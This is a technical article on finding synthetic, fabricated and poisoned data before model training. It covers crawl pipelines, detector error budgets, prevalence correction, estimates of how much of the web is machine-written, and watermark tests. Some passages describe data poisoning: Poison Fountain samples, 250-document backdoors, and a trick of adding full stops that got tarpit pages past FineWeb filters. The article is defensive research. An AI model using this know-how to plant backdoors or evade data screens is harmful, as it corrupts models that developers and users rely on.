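# Detecting fabricated and synthetic data before it enters model training

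## What gets into a training set and what a screen must find

Large AI models learn from a collection of examples called the training set. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, and an image generator learns from pictures with captions. Developers take most of the training set from the public web and add scientific papers, computer code, data tables and the judgements of paid annotators. They often do not know who or what produced a given item. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, models have written a growing share of the web. Some people have always published invented results, and a few now publish text to spoil any model that learns from it.

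Screening means examining such a collection before training and deciding what to leave out. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes the screener's usual position, which is having a corpus (a body of text) of mixed and undocumented origin, with no labels or generation logs. What a screener can still find out depends on how the material was processed earlier, so it helps to follow one page on its way into the collection.

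### From crawl to training set

A page on a gardening site can enter a training set through Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages roughly once a month and stores their raw code with the time of capture. A developer then runs the archive through a curation pipeline, which extracts, filters and deduplicates the raw crawl to produce a training set. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for most of the steps. The Olmo 3 pipeline starts with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024.

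Text extraction comes first. A program called Resiliparse strips out the markup and keeps the prose. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another web-scale pipeline, reports that Resiliparse does not reliably recover metadata a screener would want, such as the publication date. Unless the developer runs a second tool or keeps the capture time with the text, the gardening page will have no date in later steps.

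The Olmo pipeline then applies quality rules that drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages full of repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier identifies each page's language, and the pipeline keeps only pages in English. Together these steps remove 84.6% of the documents and leave 38.8 billion.

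Filtering rules are crude, and their thresholds greatly affect how much text they keep. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the conventional settings to 39.1 billion documents and kept 12.7 billion. With settings loosened for technical writing, they kept 34.2 billion. One rule, meant to catch garbled pages by their low share of alphabetic text, also removed pages full of formulas, so they lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.26. Language identification doesn't test whether text makes sense either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched more than 443 million documents of FineWeb, a public training set, and found one page from a crawler tarpit, a site that traps crawlers in endless generated pages. The page contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's filter had scored it as English with a confidence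 of 0.985.

The Olmo pipeline removes duplicates in three passes. The first removes exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents. The second compares compact fingerprints of each document's wording and removes near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion. The third cuts long repeated strings, mostly boilerplate, from the remaining documents. The final collection has 9.7 billion documents, about one for every 26 that the crawler fetched.

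The near-copy pass keeps the newest version of a page by crawl date, which makes screening harder. Suppose the gardening page first appeared in 2016 and its owner edited it in 2024, perhaps with a chatbot. The pass keeps the 2024 version and removes the 2016 one, which nobody would have suspected of being synthetic. By contrast, *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two newer language models, describes removing near-copies only within each crawl, because pages that recur across crawls were more likely to contain relevant facts.

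Next, a learned quality filter scores every page. The Olmo developers trained theirs to favour text resembling four collections (OpenHermes-2.5, ELI5, UltraChat and WildChat) over ordinary web text. Three of the four contain chatbot output, so the filter partly rewards text that resembles a chatbot's answers, and machine-written pages might score well. There is some evidence for this from DCLM, an earlier dataset whose recipe the Olmo pipeline largely follows. Zhang and colleagues ran DCLM's quality classifier on text from a service that generates deliberately faulty material, and 42.6% of that text scored above the cut-off, against 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Most of the faulty text reads like technical documentation, which may account for part of the gap.

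Mixing is the last step. The Olmo developers sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, train many tiny models on different blends to choose the proportions, and repeat the best pages. In the report's example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times. So if the gardening page is wrong but well written, the model may train on it seven times. Web pages make up 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in the final mix.

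No step in this sequence checks whether a page is true or who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sequence depends on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content.

Training sets also draw on academic papers, data tables, image collections and the work of paid annotators. The Olmo developers collected 238 million academic PDFs with their own crawler and converted them to text, and papers supply 13.6% of the final tokens. The crawler does not bypass paywalls, so papers behind them have to be licensed from publishers. The developers also discard PDFs that are more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, so bulk data tables have to come from repositories, agencies or companies. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who buys a lapsed address can change the image it points to. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that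 about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two well-known collections. Paid annotators supply labels, rankings and survey answers, and they can use a chatbot to do the work.

The evidence available to a screener depends on how the data enters the training set. A paper comes with named authors, figures and an identifier, and an annotation comes with a worker account and a completion time. A web page has little beyond its address and the time it was captured.

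### Synthetic, fabricated and planted data

Synthetic data is text, images or records produced by a generative model, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose the owner of the gardening site asks a chatbot how to prune blackcurrants and posts its correct answer without disclosing the source. A fact-checker would pass the page. To identify the page as synthetic, a screener needs either a detector, which is a program that scores an item for signs of machine generation, manipulation or fabrication, or a signal that the chatbot's maker put into its output.

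Fabricated data is results, images or records presented as observations that nobody made, whether a person or a machine produced them. Suppose a researcher writes a paper, without using AI, about forty mice that never existed. A detector of machine-written text should not flag it, because a person wrote it. An average that whole-number measurements of forty mice could not produce might expose the paper, as might a photograph that had already appeared in someone else's article.

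Planted data, which much of the research literature calls poisoned data, is material published so that a model trained on it will learn something false or harmful. Zhang and colleagues collected examples from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can use to feed bad text and code to AI crawlers. One is a fluent report of a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Another is valid code with its two branches swapped, so that it writes out an empty value exactly when there is something to write. The report passes grammar checks and the code passes syntax checks. To catch them, a screener would have to look up the team, run the code, or know where the page came from.

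These categories overlap. Poison Fountain's output is both machine-made and planted, and if a fraudster has a chatbot write up an imaginary drug trial, the result is both synthetic and fabricated. Origin, truth and purpose vary independently, so testing for one gives little information about the others.

Purpose also matters because someone who plants text can adjust it to get through a screen. Myakala and colleagues assume no adversary and address only incidental contamination, which occurs when model output is published on the same web that later models learn from. That is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out deliberate contamination, and getting past a pipeline may take only a small change. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one tarpit's pages, adding full stops to the ends of paragraphs raised the share that survived the FineWeb pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

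Synthetic data can also be useful, and developers make large amounts of it on purpose. After its main training run, Olmo 3 goes through a second stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it synthetic according to the model's report. For one synthetic set, the developers had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages. A short training run on the result raised a smaller model's score on a school-mathematics test by 27.4 points. The developers left out other synthetic sets that did worse than natural text. They could do this because they knew which model and source each batch came from and could test it separately in a small run. They can't do the same with undeclared synthetic text from the gardening site. The main problem with such text is that its origin is unknown, so a screener who deletes everything machine-made is solving a different problem from the one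 developers have.

### What goes wrong when it gets through

The best-known worry is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose diversity and rare information. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention. The paper defines early collapse as the stage when a model begins to lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning the uncommon cases. In late collapse, the model converges on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has far less variety.

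The main mechanism is sampling error. Suppose a fact appears once in every 10,000 sentences, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that the fact is missing from all of them is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. If it is missing, a successor that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give the fact a probability of zero, and if the next generation learns only from that successor, the fact never comes back. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training procedure add further errors. Shumailov and colleagues also retrained a small language model on its own output for several generations and found that it got worse, though only slightly when each generation kept a tenth of the original data.

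Researchers disagree about how far collapse threatens real developers, partly because they define the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. One image generator's error score doubled over five generations and then levelled off. Its makers called that collapse, but another group cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the alarming results assume developers delete all their data after each round and train only on the newest model's output, which no leading developer is known to do.

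Mathematical results largely support them. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that, in two simplified settings, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or is retained. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases, without those assumptions, in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast.

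Myakala and colleagues argue that accumulation helps little in practice because it requires telling real data from synthetic. That seems too strong, since a developer can retain real data by keeping crawls dated before 2022. But old crawls cannot supply new rare material, and Schaeffer and colleagues agree that there is a real danger of losing uncommon facts and minority ways of writing while average performance looks healthy.

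False facts do harm even without a feedback loop. A model learns from a fabricated study of forty mice exactly as it would from a real one, and it can repeat the result fluently to someone who has no reason to doubt it.

Planted text can also change how a model behaves. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a pool the size of Olmo's, which has 9.7 billion web documents, that would be about one document in 39 million. A screener could measure the overall share of bad material very accurately and still miss all 250.

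### Human text to compare against

Most detectors need examples of human writing to learn to recognise machine writing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) explains that developers usually collect text from before 2022, when hardly anyone used language models to write, and then have a model rewrite each piece. The two versions share their content, which pushes the detector to learn differences in style instead of topic.

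These references vary considerably in size and strictness. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts from the journal PNAS from 2009 to 2018, which leaves a four-year margin before ChatGPT. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news sentences from 2020 and 2021 with later ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the broadest reference of the three, roughly 600 billion tokens of papers, Reddit posts, news, student essays and general web text, with a cut-off of December 2022 wherever the source allowed one.

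A later cut-off date admits more text but makes it less certain that people wrote it, because language models were already in use before ChatGPT. For web pages, the archive's capture date is safer than the date printed on the page, which the site owner can set to anything. An old date is evidence only that a person wrote the text, not that its data are real, so the forty mice could just as well have appeared in 2012.

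The other weakness of such a reference is that it becomes outdated. People's vocabulary and habits change, so a detector trained on old prose can mistake new human prose for machine output. Measuring this directly on current text requires knowing who wrote it, so Ren and colleagues used older text. They simulated a world in which language models arrived after 2010, trained a small detector on scientific abstracts from that year, and tested it on later abstracts that people had certainly written. The detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% from 2020. A popular method for estimating the machine-written share of a whole collection also became less accurate. Its estimate rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020, though the true share was about zero in both years.

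Single sentences are a hard test, and a large commercial detector may hold up better. On abstracts from 2023 and 2025, one such detector, Pangram, gave estimates close to those from Ren and colleagues' own drift-resistant method. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports a change in the same direction on real academic writing, where one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 92.7% to 96.4% after ChatGPT. This result adds little, because the detector was already useless before ChatGPT and some of the later "human" texts may have been written with machine help.

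Replacing the old reference is hard. Robyn Speer has stopped updating wordfreq, a widely used record of how often people use each word in more than 40 languages. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* quotes the reason: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with companies that make detectors, and know of no solution except paying people to write and making sure they do it themselves. Even then the sample is skewed, because what people write for pay differs from what they write otherwise.

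## Setting an error budget and estimating how much of a corpus is machine-written

A detector can flag a page that a person wrote or miss one that a model wrote, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. An error budget states how many errors of each kind a developer will accept. Stating the budget in pages as well as percentages is useful because an error rate that looks negligible in a test can mean millions of misclassified pages in a crawl. Screeners can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human text by running it on human text from before ChatGPT.

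### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of bad items that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of good items that it leaves alone, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Prevalence is the true share of bad items in the collection. Together they give the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that really are bad:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

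Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate runs over one billion pages, 10% of which were written by models. It flags 90 million of the 100 million machine-written pages and 9 million of the 900 million human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If models wrote only 1% of the pages, the same detector flags 9 million machine-written pages and 9.9 million human ones, and fewer than half of its flags are right.

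| Prevalence | Machine-written pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Machine-written pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 225 million | 7.5 million | 97% | 25 million |
| 10% | 90 million | 9 million | 91% | 10 million |
| 1% | 9 million | 9.9 million | 48% | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.9 million | 10 million | 8% | 0.1 million |

At 10% prevalence, a developer who deletes every flagged page loses 9 million human pages and keeps 10 million machine-written ones, which make up 1.1% of what remains. That may be a good trade, but it would be a bad one for something as rare as 250 planted documents among 9.7 billion. A detector with the same error rates would find 225 of them and wrongly flag 97 million other documents.

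Error rates can also be much higher on the real web than in a test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Open Pangram, a freely available classifier trained on labelled human and machine text, with its threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark human text. On English pages that Common Crawl captured before 2022, the rate was 4.5%, and on pages that mixed English with another language it was 28.5%. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Sensitivity was also lower than 90%: Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully machine-written texts in RAID, a benchmark drawn largely from 2023-era models. With 72% and 4.5% in the formula, a flag is right 64% of the time at 10% prevalence and 14% of the time at 1%.

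### Choosing a threshold

Detector makers often report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad item above a random good one. AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including thresholds that would throw away half of the human web, so a screener can't use it to choose one. Suppose detector A scores 90% of synthetic pages above every human page and the other 10% below every human page. Detector B scores every synthetic page above 90% of the human pages and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a 1% false-positive rate, A catches 90% of the synthetic pages and B catches none.

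Real detectors differ less starkly, but AUC can still be misleading. In Visokay and colleagues' tests on RAID, Open Pangram had an AUC of 0.939, and no other open detector scored above 0.871. Yet at the thresholds used in the tests, Binoculars, a rival that compares a text's perplexity under two language models, caught 72.7% of the machine-written texts, while Open Pangram caught 72.0%. AUC also doesn't account for prevalence, which affects how many of the flags are wrong.

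A screener can start from the error budget instead. If the developer will give up at most 2 million of 900 million human pages, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.22%. The screener runs the detector on human pages that have gone through the same curation pipeline, finds the score that only 0.22% of them exceed, and measures sensitivity with that score as the threshold. This takes a lot of human text, because a sample of 1,000 pages would produce only about two false alarms, too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

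### A cheap pass before a costly one

Running a good detector over a whole corpus takes a lot of time or money. In Visokay and colleagues' study, Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars processed 10.6. At those speeds, a single worker would need about 385 days to check a billion pages with Open Pangram and about three years with Binoculars. The company behind Open Pangram also sells Pangram 4, a commercial detector priced by the word.

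The usual way to save money is to run a cheap detector on every page and an expensive one only on the pages the first flags. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per page, and the first flags a share r of the pages, the average cost per page is c₁ + r × c₂. With Open Pangram's measured error rates and 10% of pages machine-written, r is about 11%, so the second detector costs almost 90% less than it would if run on every page.

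Tests by Visokay and colleagues show roughly what would happen if Pangram 4 rechecked Open Pangram's flags, although they did not screen pages this way. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 1,593 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and Pangram 4 cleared all of them. Pangram 4 alone catches about 87% of the machine-written texts in RAID, but the two detectors in sequence catch only 69%, because Pangram 4 checks only the texts that Open Pangram flags. A looser threshold for Open Pangram would recover some of the missed texts but send more pages to Pangram 4.

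The second pass removes the most false alarms when the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The mistakes of Open Pangram and Binoculars on human text are nearly unrelated. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English and part-English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would therefore wrongly remove about 0.3% of those pages. It would also let through most text co-written by people and a model, since Binoculars caught only 34% of such texts in one benchmark.

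### From flagged share to prevalence

Before deciding whether to screen page by page, a developer may just want to know how much of the corpus is machine-written. The flagged share alone is a poor answer because it mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting the parts that contain prevalence gives:

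flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example above, the detector flagged 99 million pages out of a billion, or 9.9%. The correction gives (0.099 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.089 / 0.89, or 10%, which is the true share. If Open Pangram, with its 72% sensitivity and 4.5% false-positive rate, flagged 10% of a corpus, the estimated machine-written share would be 0.055 / 0.675, or about 8.1%.

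Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied a simpler version of the formula to scientific papers. They estimated the false-positive rate from papers written in 2020 to 2022 and assumed that their detector missed no machine-written papers, which gives (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate). For the Open Pangram example, the result is 5.8% instead of 8.1%. Assuming perfect sensitivity always lowers the estimate, so this version gives a useful lower bound when the real sensitivity is unknown.

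The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, estimating how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar. Its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the paper sets to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If such a classifier flagged 10% of a collection, the corrected prevalence could be as high as 10% or as low as 1%. To account for this uncertainty, the paper repeats the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data and resampled error rates, and reports the spread.

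A weak detector magnifies these errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, as Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. On text in other languages, Open Pangram's sensitivity was only 36%. Suppose it flags 10% of such a corpus and the screener believes the false-positive rate is 1% when it is really 2%. That mistake raises the estimate by about two percentage points, twice as much as it would with a 90%-sensitive detector.

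The correction fails for very rare material. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, explains that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, almost any imperfection in specificity produces more false positives than real cases. Its remedy resembles the two-pass screen. A first search picks out likely reports, 78% of which are real cases. The paper applies the correction only to these hits and adds a separate term for cases the search missed. A screener could use the same design to count fabricated or planted items.

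The correction also assumes that the error rates measured in calibration hold for the collection being studied. Ren and colleagues' experiment with older abstracts showed that these rates can drift even when no machine text is present.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Two large studies in 2026 ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl and got very different answers. The first, a Pew Research Center essay titled *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (fully machine-written). Pew counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, which made up 10% of the sample from the July 2026 crawl.

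A crawl contains many pages older than ChatGPT, so Pew Research Center also looked at pages with a publication date after its release. Of those in the July crawl, 35% scored 0.2 or more. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Pew cautions that dated pages are not a random subset. If they were typical, the two figures together would imply that only about a quarter of the crawl was newer than ChatGPT.

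The Pew team checked their results by running a commercial model, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages. It agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because both models call most pages human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. The two models flagged fairly similar percentages of pages overall. The largest gaps were in crawls from before ChatGPT, where Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages and Pangram 3.3 flagged very few. Pew did not correct its figures for false positives or missed pages.

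Visokay and colleagues did correct for both. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, using Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to a site, and sampled the top tiers more heavily because well-linked sites are rare.

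Their statistical model is a more elaborate version of the correction. It groups pages by language, length, PageRank tier and domain ending, and estimates the prevalence in each group. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges to fit the data. Uncertainty about the error rates therefore carries through to the final estimate. The 30 crawls from before 2022 supply the false-positive rates, and labelled benchmarks supply the sensitivities. The researchers then weight the groups by their actual share of the crawl. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contain text that a language model wrote or edited (95% range 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

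Machine text is much less common on the most-linked sites. The estimate is 11.6% for the most-linked tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the least-linked, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It is 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. Open Pangram's false alarm rate on English pages is higher in the most-linked tier, at 7.9%, than in the least-linked, at 2.7%. A rough calculation with these numbers and 72% sensitivity suggests that a flag is right about 54% of the time on the most-linked sites and 91% of the time on the least-linked. Filtering the whole web with a single threshold would therefore wrongly remove human-written pages at the highest rate from the most-linked sites, which are probably the ones a developer would most like to keep.

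The narrow range around 23.6% understates how uncertain the figure is. After 2022, a rise in flags can mean more machine text or more false alarms, and the data are not enough to fully separate the two. The researchers allowed the detectors' error rates to shift once, after the last control crawl. Fifteen versions of the model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no shift, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let specificity drift continuously, and the estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not distinguish that version from the one they chose using the pilot data.

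Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it catches 34% to 73% of machine text in benchmarks. Either Binoculars works badly on ordinary web pages or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. The fitted model is consistent with the first explanation. Binoculars is almost uninformative in it, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. The model also puts prevalence at about 2% in December 2021, when the true figure should have been close to zero. These problems don't cast much doubt on the steep rise, since Pew also found one with Pangram 3.3, but the estimated level could be off by several points.

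Studies of new pages give higher figures. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They did not correct this figure for detector errors. They chose Pangram v3 after it made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but that test used only 20 human and 20 machine texts for each length range.

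*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, has the highest figure. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, all with a publication date, article markup and at least 100 words, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. In the first quarter of 2026, 49.9% of the articles were primarily AI-generated, and the share had stayed near 50% for five quarters. Two of the detectors use that label when the machine-written or assisted part of an article exceeds the human part. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that the distinction between AI and human writing is unclear, because a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article.

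Graphite measured false-positive rates below 2% on older articles. The detectors also missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. With error rates that low, the correction would barely change the result. But nobody had edited the generated articles or tried to disguise them, so the real miss rate is probably higher.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as AI | Corrected for | Latest figure |
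|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram score of 0.2 or more | Nothing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram score of 0.2 or more | Nothing | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages with 500+ characters, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model | False positives and misses | 23.6% |
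| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with 500+ characters, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model | False positives and misses | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph written or assisted by a model | Nothing | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly written or assisted by a model | Nothing, but error rates measured | 49.9% |

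Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from which pages they count. Pew got 10% and 35% from the same detector and the same crawl by changing which pages it included. People also have more reason to use a chatbot for an article than for a list of opening hours. Estimates vary by language too. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

The gap between Pew's estimate of 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% is harder to explain. Part of it arises because Pew set no minimum length and scored the whole body text of each page. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without their text extraction, which is closer to Pew's result but still above it. The threshold probably explains some of the remaining gap. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT,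 while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5%, so Pew's was likely stricter and missed more machine-written pages. All four studies used a Pangram detector for at least part of their results, so their agreement that the share has risen steeply is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

These numbers won't carry over directly to a developer's corpus, because filtering and crawl dates change the machine-written share. Keeping only long English pages will raise it, since Visokay and colleagues estimate 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for the shortest ones. Including older crawls will lower it. Their growth rates imply a share of about 11% for a crawl from January 2025, and far less for one from 2022. It is safer to score a random sample of the filtered corpus and correct the result using the detector's error rates on old pages that went through the same pipeline.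 The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 10% of 10,000 random pages were flagged, the sampling error would be only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty will come from the detector's error rates.

### Scoring a whole corpus at once

SynthSentry, the method that Myakala and colleagues proposed in September 2026, skips the verdicts on individual pages. It gives one score to a whole corpus or to a shard, which is a slice of one, on the theory that small signs of machine text add up over many documents. It uses three statistics:

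- Lexical diversity, based on the number of different words relative to the total. It should fall when models write the text.
- The tail of short word sequences, meaning how quickly their frequencies drop from the commonest to the rarest. The drop should steepen as rare phrases disappear.
- Disagreement among three small language models about how predictable each document is. They should disagree less about machine text.

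The method averages each statistic over the documents, after trimming extreme values, and compares the results with text from before generative AI. If f is the list of three averages, μ the corresponding list for the older text, and Σ the matrix that records how the statistics vary together in that text, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

For a single statistic, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a corpus and the average for ordinary text. For several statistics, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary text. A corpus two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, because the second deviation adds little to the first. If the corpus is instead two above on one and two below on the other, the distance is 6.3, because that combination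 almost never occurs in ordinary text.

Setting a detector's threshold on the same documents used to fit it can produce far more false positives than intended. Myakala and colleagues first set the threshold from the scores of the 15 documents they had used to fit μ and Σ, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.05. On clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, the actual rate was 0.211. Aiming for 0.01 hardly helped, because 15 scores are too few to locate the top 1%. When they instead set the threshold by repeatedly resampling a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 0.044 and 0.067 in all six kinds of text they tried. Calibrating a page-level detector on text used to train it creates the same problem. When Visokay and colleagues removed the benchmark that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data, the detector's measured sensitivity on English fell from 90% to 73%.

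SynthSentry also requires a lot of computation. On one processor core, the three language models needed 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens, compared with at most 2.6 hours for the two word statistics. Running the models only on the 37.6% of shards that the word statistics placed near the threshold reduced computing time by about 62%. Even so, a trillion tokens would take more than a million core-hours. Myakala and colleagues scored documents one at a time without a graphics processor. Using one and scoring documents in batches would be considerably faster, though they did not measure by how much.

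The tests are too small to show whether the method works. In the main test, the researchers built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from a handful of clean sentences and six repetitive templates. The score's rank correlation with the true share of contamination was 0.930, but lexical diversity alone reached 0.969, so combining it with the other statistics made the ranking slightly worse. Crude templates are easy to spot by their vocabulary, and fluent text from a current model would be a harder test. Only other, similarly small experiments used text from real models, and the largest of those models had 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most of the "legal" and "clinical" text in the false-positive test also came from templates.

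In a further experiment, they removed the highest-scoring shards from a contaminated corpus and trained a small model on the rest. The contamination had not hurt the model's recall of eight invented facts, so filtering could do little to improve it. Recall dropped once they had removed 75% of the shards, because by then they were also removing the text that contained the facts.

SynthSentry's creators have not yet compared it with the obvious alternative of running an ordinary detector on every document and averaging the results. For now, much more evidence supports the page-level detector with the prevalence correction. That detector also gives a percentage, which a developer can check against a budget, whereas SynthSentry gives only a distance from older text.

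## Reading watermarks and origin records

A watermark is a statistical signal that a generator puts into its output and that someone with the key can recognise. An origin record is signed metadata attached to a file that states how someone made and edited it. Screeners benefit from checking for both before running any other detector, because neither test depends on a guess about how people write. Open Pangram, a detector that does depend on such a guess, had a false-positive rate on real web pages several times higher than its threshold was meant to allow. With a watermark, the screener can calculate the false-positive rate in advance from probability theory, and that rate doesn't change as people's vocabulary changes.

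### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that many later text watermarks build on. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The scheme intervenes just before the model picks a token:

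1. A hash function turns the preceding token, together with a secret key if the provider uses one, into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which makes green tokens more probable.
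4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Anyone with the hash function and the key can rebuild every split from the finished text and count the green tokens, without running the model. A writer who doesn't know the rule picks green tokens at the rate γ, by luck. In a text of T tokens, such a writer produces γT green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the actual count is G, the test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the average:

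z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose the chatbot's advice on blackcurrants runs to 200 tokens, γ is 0.25, and 90 of the tokens are green. About 50 would be green by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12, so z is 40 / 6.12, or about 6.5. Under a normal approximation, about one in 31 billion human-written texts would score that high.

The normal curve is a poor approximation this far from the average. If each token has an independent 25% chance of being green, the exact probability of 90 or more is about one in 1.5 billion, 20 times the normal curve's estimate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses an exact binomial test for this reason, and colours each token independently so that the test applies. The difference is smaller at realistic thresholds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4. The normal curve gives a false-positive rate of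 3 in 100,000 at that threshold, while the exact rate for 200 tokens and γ = 0.25 is about 6 in 100,000.

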